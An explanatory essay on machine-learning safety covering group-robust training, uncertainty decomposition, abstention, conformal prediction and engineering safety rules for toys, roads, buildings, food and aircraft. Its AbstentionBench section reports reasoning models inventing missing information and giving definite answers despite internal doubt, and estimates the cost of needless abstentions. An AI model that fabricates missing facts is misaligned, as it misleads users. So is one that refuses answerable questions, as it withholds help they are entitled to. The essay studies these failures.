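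A common version, Group DRO, divides the training data into groups, such as patients from different hospitals. At each step of training, groups with high loss get more weight, so the model focuses on the group it handles worst. On an income-prediction task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), accuracy on the worst group was only 8% with ordinary training, 56% with Group DRO, and 61% with a method that also treated each group's own distribution as uncertain. A DRO method that did not use the groups reached only 3%, so the choice of which set of distributions to consider can matter more than the decision to train for the worst case.

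Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Group DRO under harder conditions. One of their datasets consists of microscope images of healthy tissue and tissue with metastatic breast cancer from two hospitals. The images are tinted pink at one hospital and purple at the other. They arranged the data so that nearly all the cancerous tissue came from one hospital and nearly all the healthy tissue from the other. A model with ordinary training scored 99% on held-out images from the same mixture, but only 55% on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and tissue type, because it had mostly learned to tell the hospitals apart. Its accuracy on the worst group was 9%. Group DRO raised this to 54%, with only eight training images from each rare combination.

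The results were much less consistent elsewhere. On a second arrangement of the tissue images, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42% to 76% with the true group labels, but lowered it to 39% with labels from an automatic tool. On photographs of faces with a misleading watermark, it lowered accuracy from 7% to 5% with the true labels and raised it to 41% with the tool's imperfect labels. Delzer and Bender applied the method to models that had already learned the shortcut, so these results may understate how well it works when used from the start of training.

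Small groups cause other problems. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is one of several works to note that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and it reports that one remedy is to discard some of the examples with the highest loss. This helps if those examples are mislabelled scans, but they could be correct scans of the rare patients whom robust training was meant to protect. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) explains that training on a small dataset can put all the weight on one difficult group, and adds a penalty that keeps the weights more even.

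Training on regret should avoid wasting effort on groups that are hard for every model. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) tried this with patients who had taken different medical tests. A patient with only a questionnaire is harder to diagnose than one who also has blood results, so a higher loss needn't mean that the model could do better for her. On health-survey data they arranged to make the best achievable loss differ between groups, their method had a worst-group regret of 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for other methods.

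However, the developer has to estimate $R^*(\theta)$, which is difficult with little data. Konti and colleagues' method did worse than the others on a version of their heart-disease data where four hospitals recorded no features in common. Its worst-group regret was 0.219, against 0.178 to 0.201 for the other methods. They suspect that poor estimates for the smallest hospitals were part of the reason. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, an allowance for statistical error cut the estimate of the best achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so almost all of that hospital's loss looked avoidable, even if it was not.

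### A circumstance that nobody listed

All of these methods except expected risk minimise a worst case, but only within a set that somebody chose. Suppose model C relies on a mark that the scanner's software prints in the corner of each image, and an update removes the mark. C might then be wrong half the time. The hospital listed only two kinds of patient, so it could not have foreseen this from the table or any of the four rules.

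*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a real case of this kind. A method designed to protect minority groups did slightly better than competing methods on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the researchers changed the kind of examples within the minority group. The method accounted only for changes in the group's size.

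Making the set larger gives more protection but makes the model more cautious. Löhr and colleagues show that when the set contains every possible distribution, their rule protects equally against every possible outcome and makes no use of the training data. With the usual loss for probability forecasts, a program that used this rule to choose between "tumour" and "no tumour" would give each a probability of 50% for every patient.

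Robust training doesn't protect a model as generally as a safety factor protects a bridge. Thicker steel helps against heavy lorries, poor materials and some failures nobody has thought of, because they all act on the bridge through the same load. A model that works across many hospitals may well cope better with a new one, but its worst-case score is no guarantee of how it will perform at hospitals outside that set.

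### Removing the hazard

Engineers who can't list every way an airship's hydrogen could catch fire can use a gas that doesn't burn, which is Varshney's example of inherently safe design. For machine learning, he proposes using models that people can interpret and excluding features with no causal relation to the outcome. He accepts that both measures may reduce accuracy somewhat when the data in use match the training data. In the table, the developer would give up A's 1% to avoid the 12%.

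Excluding a feature removes a hazard. If the tissue model received images without colour, the pink and purple tints could not mislead it, and no one would have to predict which hospitals might use it or what dyes they had. The images might still differ in sharpness or contrast, though. Removing colour could also make the model worse at detecting cancer, because pathologists use colour to recognise it.

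In diagnosis, "causal" should be read broadly to include a disease's effects as well as its causes. A doctor is right to consider a fever when diagnosing an infection because the infection causes the fever. But neither the tint nor the cancer causes the other, and they occur together only because of where the samples came from. Developers often can't tell from the data alone which kind of relation a feature has to the outcome, so they have to know something about how the data was produced.

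Interpretability is less clearly a form of inherently safe design. IBM's readable model of resignations had still learned misleading rules about an old acquisition, and it became safer only because somebody recognised that they were misleading.

An airship without hydrogen is safe from a hydrogen fire even if nobody inspects it. Deleting a hazardous feature from a model is inherently safe in the same way. Interpretability is a procedural safeguard that lets people inspect the model and helps them decide which feature to delete, but it doesn't remove the hazard itself. A short list of rules leaves less room for hidden quirks than a neural network does, but training selects the rules that best fit past data, and a quirk can fit that data very well.

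Varshney and Alemzadeh, by contrast, accept readable models as inherently safe design but not explanations produced afterwards for an opaque model, because such an explanation is not the rule that the model uses. This is a good reason to trust a readable model's rules more than an explanation, but explanations can still be useful. Delzer and Bender tested a method that alters images until the model changes its answer, checks whether the right answer has changed too, and retrains the model on the cases where it hasn't. On one version of the watermarked faces, this raised worst-group accuracy from 1% to 84%, compared with 43% for Group DRO, but on the second arrangement of the tissue images, it lowered accuracy from 42% to 36%. The checking was also easier than it might be in practice, because they used a model trained on balanced data in place of a human expert.

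### Warnings, audits and open data

Procedural safeguards can help in choosing which circumstances to consider, because they bring in people who know things the developer doesn't. For example, a radiographer may know that her department is about to replace its scanners, and the hospital could add this to its list of circumstances before choosing a model.

In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model, held only two images from each of the smallest groups. A model that is right half the time about such images has a one in four chance of getting both right. The warning software that Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend would have been useful here, because it could warn developers that a perfect score on two images is very weak evidence of a model's accuracy.

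Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that outsiders need a system's data as well as its code to audit it, because a model's behaviour depends on both. The tissue model's code would not reveal the problem with the two hospitals, but anyone who sorted the images by hospital could see that one set was pink and the other purple. However, hospitals can't simply publish patients' records, and companies may not want to give away data that they sell or use to compete. An auditor could find the same fault by examining the data under a confidentiality agreement, though fewer people would see the data.

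For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating rare events, such as faulty sensors or a novice surgeon's wrong commands, to find out whether the robot still makes safe decisions. This lets developers study failures without waiting for them to injure patients. They can also learn when the robot should stop and leave the operation to the surgeon, although the robot must be able to recognise these situations when they occur.

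## Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart in a trained model?

A robot that hands over to the surgeon, or a program that passes a strange scan to a radiologist, needs an estimate of how uncertain its output is. It also helps to know why the output is uncertain. If the scan is blurry, a radiologist may do no better with it, and the patient needs another test. If the training data included nobody like this patient, an experienced radiologist may still recognise the disease.

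Most classifiers output only a probability, which does not show whether the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data.

### Splitting the entropy

To find out how well the data support the percentage, developers usually train several neural networks, perhaps five or ten, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions for the same scan. The predictions should be close together where the data are enough to settle the answer, and more spread out where the data are sparse, because the random start then has more influence. A method that needs less computation is to train one network, estimate which other settings of its parameters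 would fit the data about as well, and sample from those.

The method measures uncertainty by entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. A certain answer has an entropy of 0, and two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If $M$ models give the predictions $p_1$ to $p_M$, with average $\bar p$, the split is

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I.$$

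The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average of the models' own entropies, which developers take as the aleatoric part. The remainder, $I$, is the epistemic part. It is zero when all the models give the same prediction and grows as their predictions move apart. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as how much knowing the right model parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

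The table shows the split for three patients and two models, with invented predictions.

| Probability of a tumour from each model | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0% and 2% | 1% | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.010 |

A hospital that saw only the average would treat the first two patients alike, even though both models give the first patient's diagnosis a 50% probability and one of the models must be badly wrong about the second patient.

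The third patient has the same numbers as machine B, which was equally likely to be a kind that causes harm in 0% of uses or a kind that causes harm in 2%. B's owner has no idea which kind it is, yet the epistemic part is only 0.01 bits. Either kind is nearly always harmless in a single use, so learning which kind it is would hardly change the forecast for the next use. Entropy also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be.

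Researchers first wanted to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for practical reasons. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used the distinction to choose which data to collect next, since collecting more data wastes money when the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

### Ignorance or disagreement?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) asked in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* whether the two parts behave as their names suggest. They considered a learner with no data, for which every probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. All of its uncertainty should come from missing knowledge, but the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when only 0% and 100% remain possible, even though the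 learner has by then ruled out everything in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

A Bayesian can defend 0.72 bits as the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning the true probability, if every probability really is equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues answer that an even spread may only reflect ignorance, in which case the remaining uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The same disagreement came up over machine B.

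Other definitions of epistemic uncertainty give different answers. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, compare several on a case where the only models that still fit predict 0% and 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is highest if it means disagreement between models, and close to its lowest if it means the number of models that still fit. Some researchers instead measure it by how far the input lies from the training data, which can't be determined in this case without knowing where the data are.

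Wimmer and colleagues also tested the formula on real models. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of what was available, the aleatoric estimate fell from a high starting point in three of four cases. Collecting more images does not make any of them less blurry, so the early estimates must have included uncertainty from missing knowledge. When they shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even though accuracy fell sharply.

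In another test, they trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both estimation methods. With networks sampled around a single trained one, nearly all the increase was epistemic, but with separately trained networks, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose. A developer who relied on the split would therefore have attributed the models' uncertainty about the same shapes to different causes depending on the method.

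### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If the two estimates measure different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh used 19 methods of estimating uncertainty to look for such images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories.

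Twelve of the methods produce the range of predictions that the entropy formula needs. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 means both estimates put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. Using a different formula for the split, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

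Two unrelated tools worked better. One, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an image's learned features lie from those of the training images. It was the best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, but its scores had no relation to how much people disagreed about an image's label, which the study used as a measure of true ambiguity. The other, an ordinary network's confidence, tracked that disagreement moderately. The correlation between the two tools was only 0.15.

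However, the developers had tuned the Mahalanobis method on the same corruptions, at the same strength, as those used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger. The method is therefore good mainly at detecting hazards that someone has already listed.

The study may understate how well the entropy split works, because it used models fully trained on large datasets, which may have little epistemic uncertainty left. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also testing models trained on small datasets. But Wimmer and colleagues' results with 1% of the data give little reason to expect the split to work better on such models.

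### How a new sensor turns chance into missing knowledge

Even a perfect formula would separate the two kinds of uncertainty only for a particular set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that extra features can reduce the aleatoric part, as the blood test did for the hospital with the blurry scanner. With the scan alone, each patient with the shadow had a 20% chance of a tumour, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty, all aleatoric. Adding the blood test lowers the average to 0.28 bits once doctors know how to interpret the results.

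On the day the hospital buys the test, though, it may have no records that link blood results to tumours. Its doctors are then as uncertain about each patient as they were the day before, but more data can now remove 0.44 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so that part has changed from chance to missing knowledge.

The choice of model has a similar effect. Suppose a tumour is impossible in the half of patients with middling levels of some hormone, and has a probability of 20% in the half with very low or very high levels. The best straight line through these data is flat and gives everyone a 10% chance. Ten straight-line models trained on a million patients would all give 10%, so the formula would give 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that could fit a curve would lower the average aleatoric uncertainty to 0.36 bits. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a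 long-running disagreement about how to classify the uncertainty that the curve removes. Some researchers call it aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it from a straight-line model, and others call it epistemic because a better kind of model would remove it.

The main lesson for safety is that models can agree because they share a fault. If developers had trained ten networks on the pink and purple tissue images, all ten would probably have relied on the tint. They would then have made the same wrong predictions with high confidence, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would have been close to zero.

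According to Kirchhof and colleagues, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the two labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. If so, a developer could seem to reduce epistemic uncertainty just by declaring some of it to be chance. The general definition of safety would still cover that uncertainty, because it also counts risk. If the hospital declares the uncertainty from its blurry scans irreducible, the tumours it misses are still harm, and it still has a reason to buy the blood test.

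Conversations make the labels even less stable. The release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country, so a chatbot that has to answer at once faces uncertainty it cannot reduce, but it can reduce that uncertainty if it is able to ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a set of Google queries. They would prefer chatbots to ask follow-up questions and explain in words what they are uncertain about, rather than report a number for each kind of uncertainty. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, complain that most research on language models' uncertainty still deals with single questions and answers.

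Kirchhof and colleagues find the two terms useful for conveying roughly what a method is for and for choosing training data, and do not want to abolish them. They ask researchers who use the terms to say exactly what they mean.

### Uncertainty that changes a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and propose replacing the distinction. They argue that researchers use the two terms for many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the average entropy of today's models, or the entropy that would remain after endless training, and these can all differ. They see the entropy split as only an estimate of how much further data would reduce a model's uncertainty, and the estimate can be very poor when data are scarce. They showed this with models simple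 enough for them to calculate the exact answer.

Their alternative starts from a decision and its costs. Uncertainty is the expected loss from the best available action,

$$h[p]=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell(a,z)],$$

where $a$ is an action, $z$ is the unknown fact, $\ell$ is the loss and $p$ describes what the decision-maker believes about $z$. If the action is to state a probability and the loss is the usual one for such forecasts, $h$ is the entropy. With squared error it is the variance. The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower $h$.

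The hospital must decide whether to call a patient back. In an invented example, missing a tumour carries a loss of 100 units, calling back a healthy patient carries a loss of 1, and the other outcomes carry no loss. Two models give one patient tumour probabilities of 5% and 15%, and give another patient 0% and 2%.

| | 5% and 15% | 0% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part of the entropy (bits) | 0.021 | 0.010 |
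| Expected cost now | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Expected cost after learning which model is right | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Under the entropy split, the first patient has twice as much epistemic uncertainty as the second. But the hospital should call the first patient back whichever model is right, so finding out which one is right would not reduce the expected loss. For the second patient, finding out would halve the expected loss, because half the time the hospital could safely send the patient home.

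This fits the general definition of safety better than entropy does, since it measures missing knowledge by its consequences. It also handles the earlier case of the patient who had no use for an exact death rate because they were going to have the operation anyway. But someone has to specify how bad each outcome would be, and Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that this can be hard in practice. They also warn that a model's own uncertainty, however it is defined, is not a reliable sign that people can trust the model. Developers have to check it against outside evidence.

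### When should a model abstain?

Varshney's main example of safe fail in machine learning is the reject option, in which a model gives no prediction and a person examines the case instead. The simplest rule for using it depends only on the chance of error, not on which kind of uncertainty causes it. If a wrong diagnosis costs 100 units and a reliable check by a radiologist costs 5 (invented figures again), the hospital should send the radiologist every case with more than a 5% chance of error.

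The rule needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error. Classifiers are usually least confident near the decision boundary, where the most likely answer changes. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this reasonable where data are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the region where the two classes actually overlap. Where there are no data, the boundary's position depends on the developer's assumptions, so distance from it is a poor guide to the chance of error.

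Suppose a model diagnoses tumours from the width of a shadow. All the shadows in its training data are under 10 millimetres wide, and it gives a shadow $w$ millimetres wide a tumour probability of $1/(1+e^{-(w-5)})$, which is 50% at 5 millimetres and 99.3% at 10. If a patient has a surgical plate that casts a shadow 30 millimetres wide, the formula gives a chance of about one in 70 billion that the shadow is not a tumour. This prediction is more confident than the model's prediction for any shadow in the training data, even though that data includes nothing close to 30 millimetres wide.

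A simple check that the shadow lies within the range of the training data would help, but training several models of this kind would not, since any curve that rises between 0 and 10 millimetres will be close to 100% at 30. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a method that first tests whether an input is too far from the data and then looks at the classifier's uncertainty. Either test can stop the prediction.

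The evidence that abstention helps with ordinary errors is encouraging. Mucsányi and colleagues used each method to reject the images with the most uncertain predictions, then measured accuracy on the rest. An ordinary network correctly classified 78.5% of the images with none rejected. Accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was above 91% for nearly every method, and few methods did better than the ordinary network's own confidence.

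On corrupted ImageNet photographs, too, wrong predictions tended to have higher uncertainty than right ones, almost as reliably as before corruption, even when accuracy had fallen below 25%. On CIFAR-10, this ranking got worse as accuracy fell. Even a good ranking isn't enough if the hospital has planned for too few refusals. With 25% accuracy and radiologists who can check only one scan in ten, at least 72% of the unchecked predictions would be wrong, even if every prediction they checked was wrong.

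Abstaining is also safe only if what happens next is safe. A radiologist can review a scan later, but a car on a motorway has to act before a person could look at the image. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that when decisions must be made in milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch will work, which stops the system in a reasonable way. Designers then have to make sure that stopping is less dangerous than carrying on.

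### Language models that answer anyway

Chatbots can abstain in more ways than a classifier, for instance by asking a question or pointing out a mistake in the user's question. If a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the chatbot should ask for it. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises or no known answer, and others lacked essential information. To make some of the questions that lacked information, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

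The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters doing about equally well.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that the extra training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They expressed doubt more often in their intermediate steps than in their answers, but still gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions but mostly left abstention the same or made it worse. The researchers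 suspect the cause is the training, which rewards definite, checkable answers.

Another language model classified which responses counted as abstentions, and its labels matched people's 88% of the time. Random errors of that size would tend to make models look more alike, so they would not explain the gap. But the researchers checked these labels on responses from two models without reasoning training, and they may be less accurate for the others. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not describe the chatbots people use in late 2026.

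A prompt that told models when to abstain led them to abstain in more of the cases where they should, without causing many more needless refusals. Other work suggests that models often fail to act on information they already have. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs in reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when the models failed to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such rewards help models abstain when a task leaves out necessary information.

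*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain with one fixed phrase, "I don't know", which a program can detect without a judge. The paper's version of AbstentionBench has 8,220 questions, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. The test includes both kinds of question because a model that always refused would have perfect recall on the unanswerable ones but would also refuse the 4,542 answerable ones.

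Unanswerable questions are presumably much rarer in most real uses, which makes needless abstentions a bigger problem. Suppose 20 questions in 1,000 are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 80% of those and on 5% of the rest. It will abstain correctly 16 times and needlessly 49 times. Users who find that about three in four abstentions are needless may learn to disregard them, including the 16 correct ones.

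Artificial questions may also differ from the ones people really ask, a problem *EARS* (2026) raises about tests that alter answerable questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) offers some evidence that artificial cases can still be informative. It asks models about nonexistent concepts and reports that their behaviour reliably predicts how they handle rare real ones. That would be useful for safety because developers can invent any number of diseases, while rare diseases with good records are hard to find.

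### A guarantee without the split

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer, without identifying what causes the uncertainty. It works with any model, because a poor model produces larger sets.

The hospital sets aside some patients with known diagnoses, say 99, before training. For each of them it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. To be right 90% of the time, it sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its limit. If the limit is 0.7, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 60% for flu, 35% for pneumonia and 5% for tuberculosis would get a set containing flu and pneumonia. The hospital could act on sets with a single diagnosis and send the other patients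 to a doctor.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and then the set contains the correct diagnosis. In general, with $n$ patients set aside and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the limit is the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and

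$$P(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a patient with record $X$ and $Y$ is the correct diagnosis.

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hide a group for whom the method fails. If 95% of patients are adults, the sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 94% of adults and only 14% of children and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also limits how often the sets are wrong, regardless of how much harm each error does. If 5% of patients have tumours, a method could leave the tumour out of all their sets and still meet the guarantee by being right for everyone else.

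Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability, which is that the new patient is as likely as any of the 99 to have any given place in the order. If the hospital opens a children's ward and half of its patients are now children, the sets will contain the correct diagnosis only 54% of the time, even though the model and the limit are the same. The hospital could correct for this by giving more weight to the children among the 99, if it knew that the ward was going to open and the 99 included enough children.

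Without that knowledge, it can still count how many sets are right. If doctors confirm the diagnoses of the next 20 patients, about 11 of the sets should be right instead of 18. If the guarantee still held, the chance of 11 or fewer being right would be less than one in 10,000.

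## How do established engineering fields write safety into rules?

Companies that make toys, roads, buildings, food and aircraft usually have a limit to meet or a test to pass. A hospital that uses conformal prediction, however, has to choose its own error rate. It might allow 10%, but no regulator has told it whether that is low enough.

Long-established engineering safety rules are also a check on the general definition. If safety includes reducing epistemic uncertainty, they should make some allowance for what engineers don't know. The five rules below differ in the harm they target, the chance of harm they accept and the allowance they make for ignorance.

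### Lead and small parts in toys

Lead can damage a child's brain, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) limits how much lead may dissolve out of a toy. Laboratories measure this with an acid like the one in the stomach. The limit is 2.0 milligrams per kilogram for dry or pliable materials such as modelling clay, 0.5 for liquid or sticky ones, and 23 for material scraped off a surface. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation entered into force in January 2026, but most of it will apply only from August 2030.

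The United States limits total lead content, whether or not the lead can escape. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) allows 100 parts per million (100 milligrams per kilogram) in any part a child can reach, and 90 in paint. A hypothetical modelling clay that contains 150 milligrams of lead per kilogram but releases only 1 would pass the European test and fail the American one, while a clay that contains 80 and releases 5 would fail the European test and pass the American one.

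The test for choking hazards is simpler. Toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must be too large to swallow or inhale. American laboratories check this with a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a young child's throat. If a part fits inside, the toy fails. Neither the lead rules nor the choking rules state an acceptable chance of harm.

European lawmakers set the limit for lead in toys at half the value that scientists consider safe. The regulation's reason is that manufacturers should not add anything so toxic on purpose, so the limit leaves room only for the traces that remain after good manufacturing. It does not present the halving as a safety factor of 2, although it looks like one. It is doubtful that a safe value exists, since the World Health Organization says that no level of exposure to lead is known to be harmless. According to a European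 Parliament text (2025), the Commission will ask the European Chemicals Agency for a new opinion on lead in toys within two years of the regulation's entry into force.

Past incidents and cost did much to shape the American limit on lead in children's products. Congress passed it in 2008 after widespread recalls of toys and jewellery containing lead, according to *Regulatory Compliance*, a page by the furniture trade association AHFA. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Children’s products containing lead; lead paint rule*, set a limit of 300 parts per million from 2009 and lowered it to 100 from 2011, except for products where the regulator found the lower figure "not technologically feasible". Metal parts of children's bicycles may still contain 300 parts per million. The lead in them is just as toxic, though children probably put bicycles in their mouths less often than toys.

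### The sharpest bend on a road

A car on a bend needs a sideways force to stop it from going straight on. Friction between the tyres and the road supplies part of the force, and banking the road supplies the rest. Designers calculate the minimum radius as

$$R=\frac{V^2}{127\,(e+f)},$$

where $R$ is the radius in metres, $V$ is the speed in kilometres per hour that the road is designed for, and $e$ is the slope of the banking. The friction that the designer relies on, $f$, is a fraction of the car's weight. The number 127 combines gravity with the conversion of units.

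At 100 km/h, with a banking of 6% and a friction of 0.12, a common American value at that speed, the minimum radius is 10,000/(127 × 0.18), or about 437 metres.

Suppose worn tyres on a wet road can provide a friction coefficient of 0.35. A car on this bend would then start to slide at about 151 km/h, which leaves a large margin. But highway engineers chose values like 0.12 mainly by studying how much sideways force drivers find uncomfortable, so the margin against skidding comes partly from a limit set for comfort.

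The margin also disappears in conditions the formula leaves out. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car would start to slide at about 94 km/h, below the design speed. A lorry with a high load may tip over before it slides, and the formula doesn't capture this because it treats every vehicle as a single point.

### Extra strength in structures

Modern building codes split the old safety factor into several partial factors, one for each kind of load and material. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structures, recommend multiplying the structure's own weight by 1.35 and changeable loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.5. Designers also divide the strength of reinforcing steel by 1.15 and the strength of concrete by 1.5.

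Suppose a concrete floor weighs 100 kilonewtons and has to carry another 50. The designer plans for 100 × 1.35 + 50 × 1.5 = 210 kilonewtons. If the steel is the weakest part, it must have a stated strength of 210 × 1.15, or about 242 kilonewtons, which is 1.6 times the actual load. The real margin is usually larger, because 95% of samples of a material exceed its stated strength.

The factor is lower for the structure's own weight because engineers can predict the weight of concrete better than the weight of a crowd. Some of the allowance therefore covers measured variation, which is aleatoric uncertainty. But the Eurocodes also allow for error in the formulas designers use to calculate loads and strengths, which is epistemic uncertainty.

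For an ordinary building, the Eurocodes aim for a probability of failure of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. They describe this as a notional figure for comparing designs, because the real failure rate depends heavily on human error, which their partial safety factors do not take into account. This conflicts with Hansson, who gave human error as one of five reasons for safety factors. Extra strength may well save a building whose designer made a mistake, but the Eurocodes rely on checking and supervision to deal with mistakes.

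### Safe intake of a food chemical

Regulators often set the safe intake of a food chemical by finding the highest dose that had no harmful effect on animals and dividing it by 100. For the sweetener aspartame, that dose was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so the European limit is 40. A 70-kilogram adult could have 2,800 milligrams a day, the amount in 9 to 14 cans of diet drink.

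Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Toxicologists now usually explain it as 10 × 10. The first 10 allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals in the study, and the second allows for people who are more sensitive than average. The limit is an amount that someone could consume every day for life without appreciable risk to health, but regulators do not specify what probability of harm counts as "appreciable".

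Toxicologists change the safety factor when they know more or less than usual about a chemical. They can reduce the part that covers differences between species if studies show that people clear the chemical from their bodies as fast as rats do. They can increase the factor if important studies are missing. A 1996 US law requires an additional factor of 10 for pesticides in food, to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe.

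However, a limit based on the no-effect dose can be higher because less is known. Suppose a dose harms 5% of animals. A study of 20 animals has a 36% chance of finding no harm, while a study of 50 has only an 8% chance. The smaller study is therefore more likely to miss the harm and lead to a higher limit. Partly for this reason, European food-safety scientists now prefer to fit a curve to the results at all doses and estimate the dose that would cause a small, chosen amount of harm. They use the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range, which is wider when fewer animals are tested.

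### Catastrophic failures in large aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its current system safety rule for large aircraft in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule covers "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft, such as losing all control of the rudder, regardless of which faults led to them. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is.

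The regulation gives no figure for "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, puts it at about one in a billion per flight hour, or $10^{-9}$. The limits for the less severe classes of failure condition are $10^{-7}$ for "hazardous" and $10^{-5}$ for "major".

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated from past accidents that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore aimed for fewer than one system-caused accident in ten million hours. Since checking the total was impractical, they made the rough assumption that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion flight hours.

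Suppose that all the aircraft of one model fly 75 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.075 times, so it would probably never happen. But 100 such conditions would be expected to cause seven or eight accidents.

A probability target might not be enough, because failures can share a cause. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of two pumps, and each has a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about $9\times10^{-10}$, which meets the target. But if one failure in 100 comes from something that disables both pumps, such as dirty fluid, the chance is at least $3\times10^{-7}$, more than 300 times higher. FAA guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

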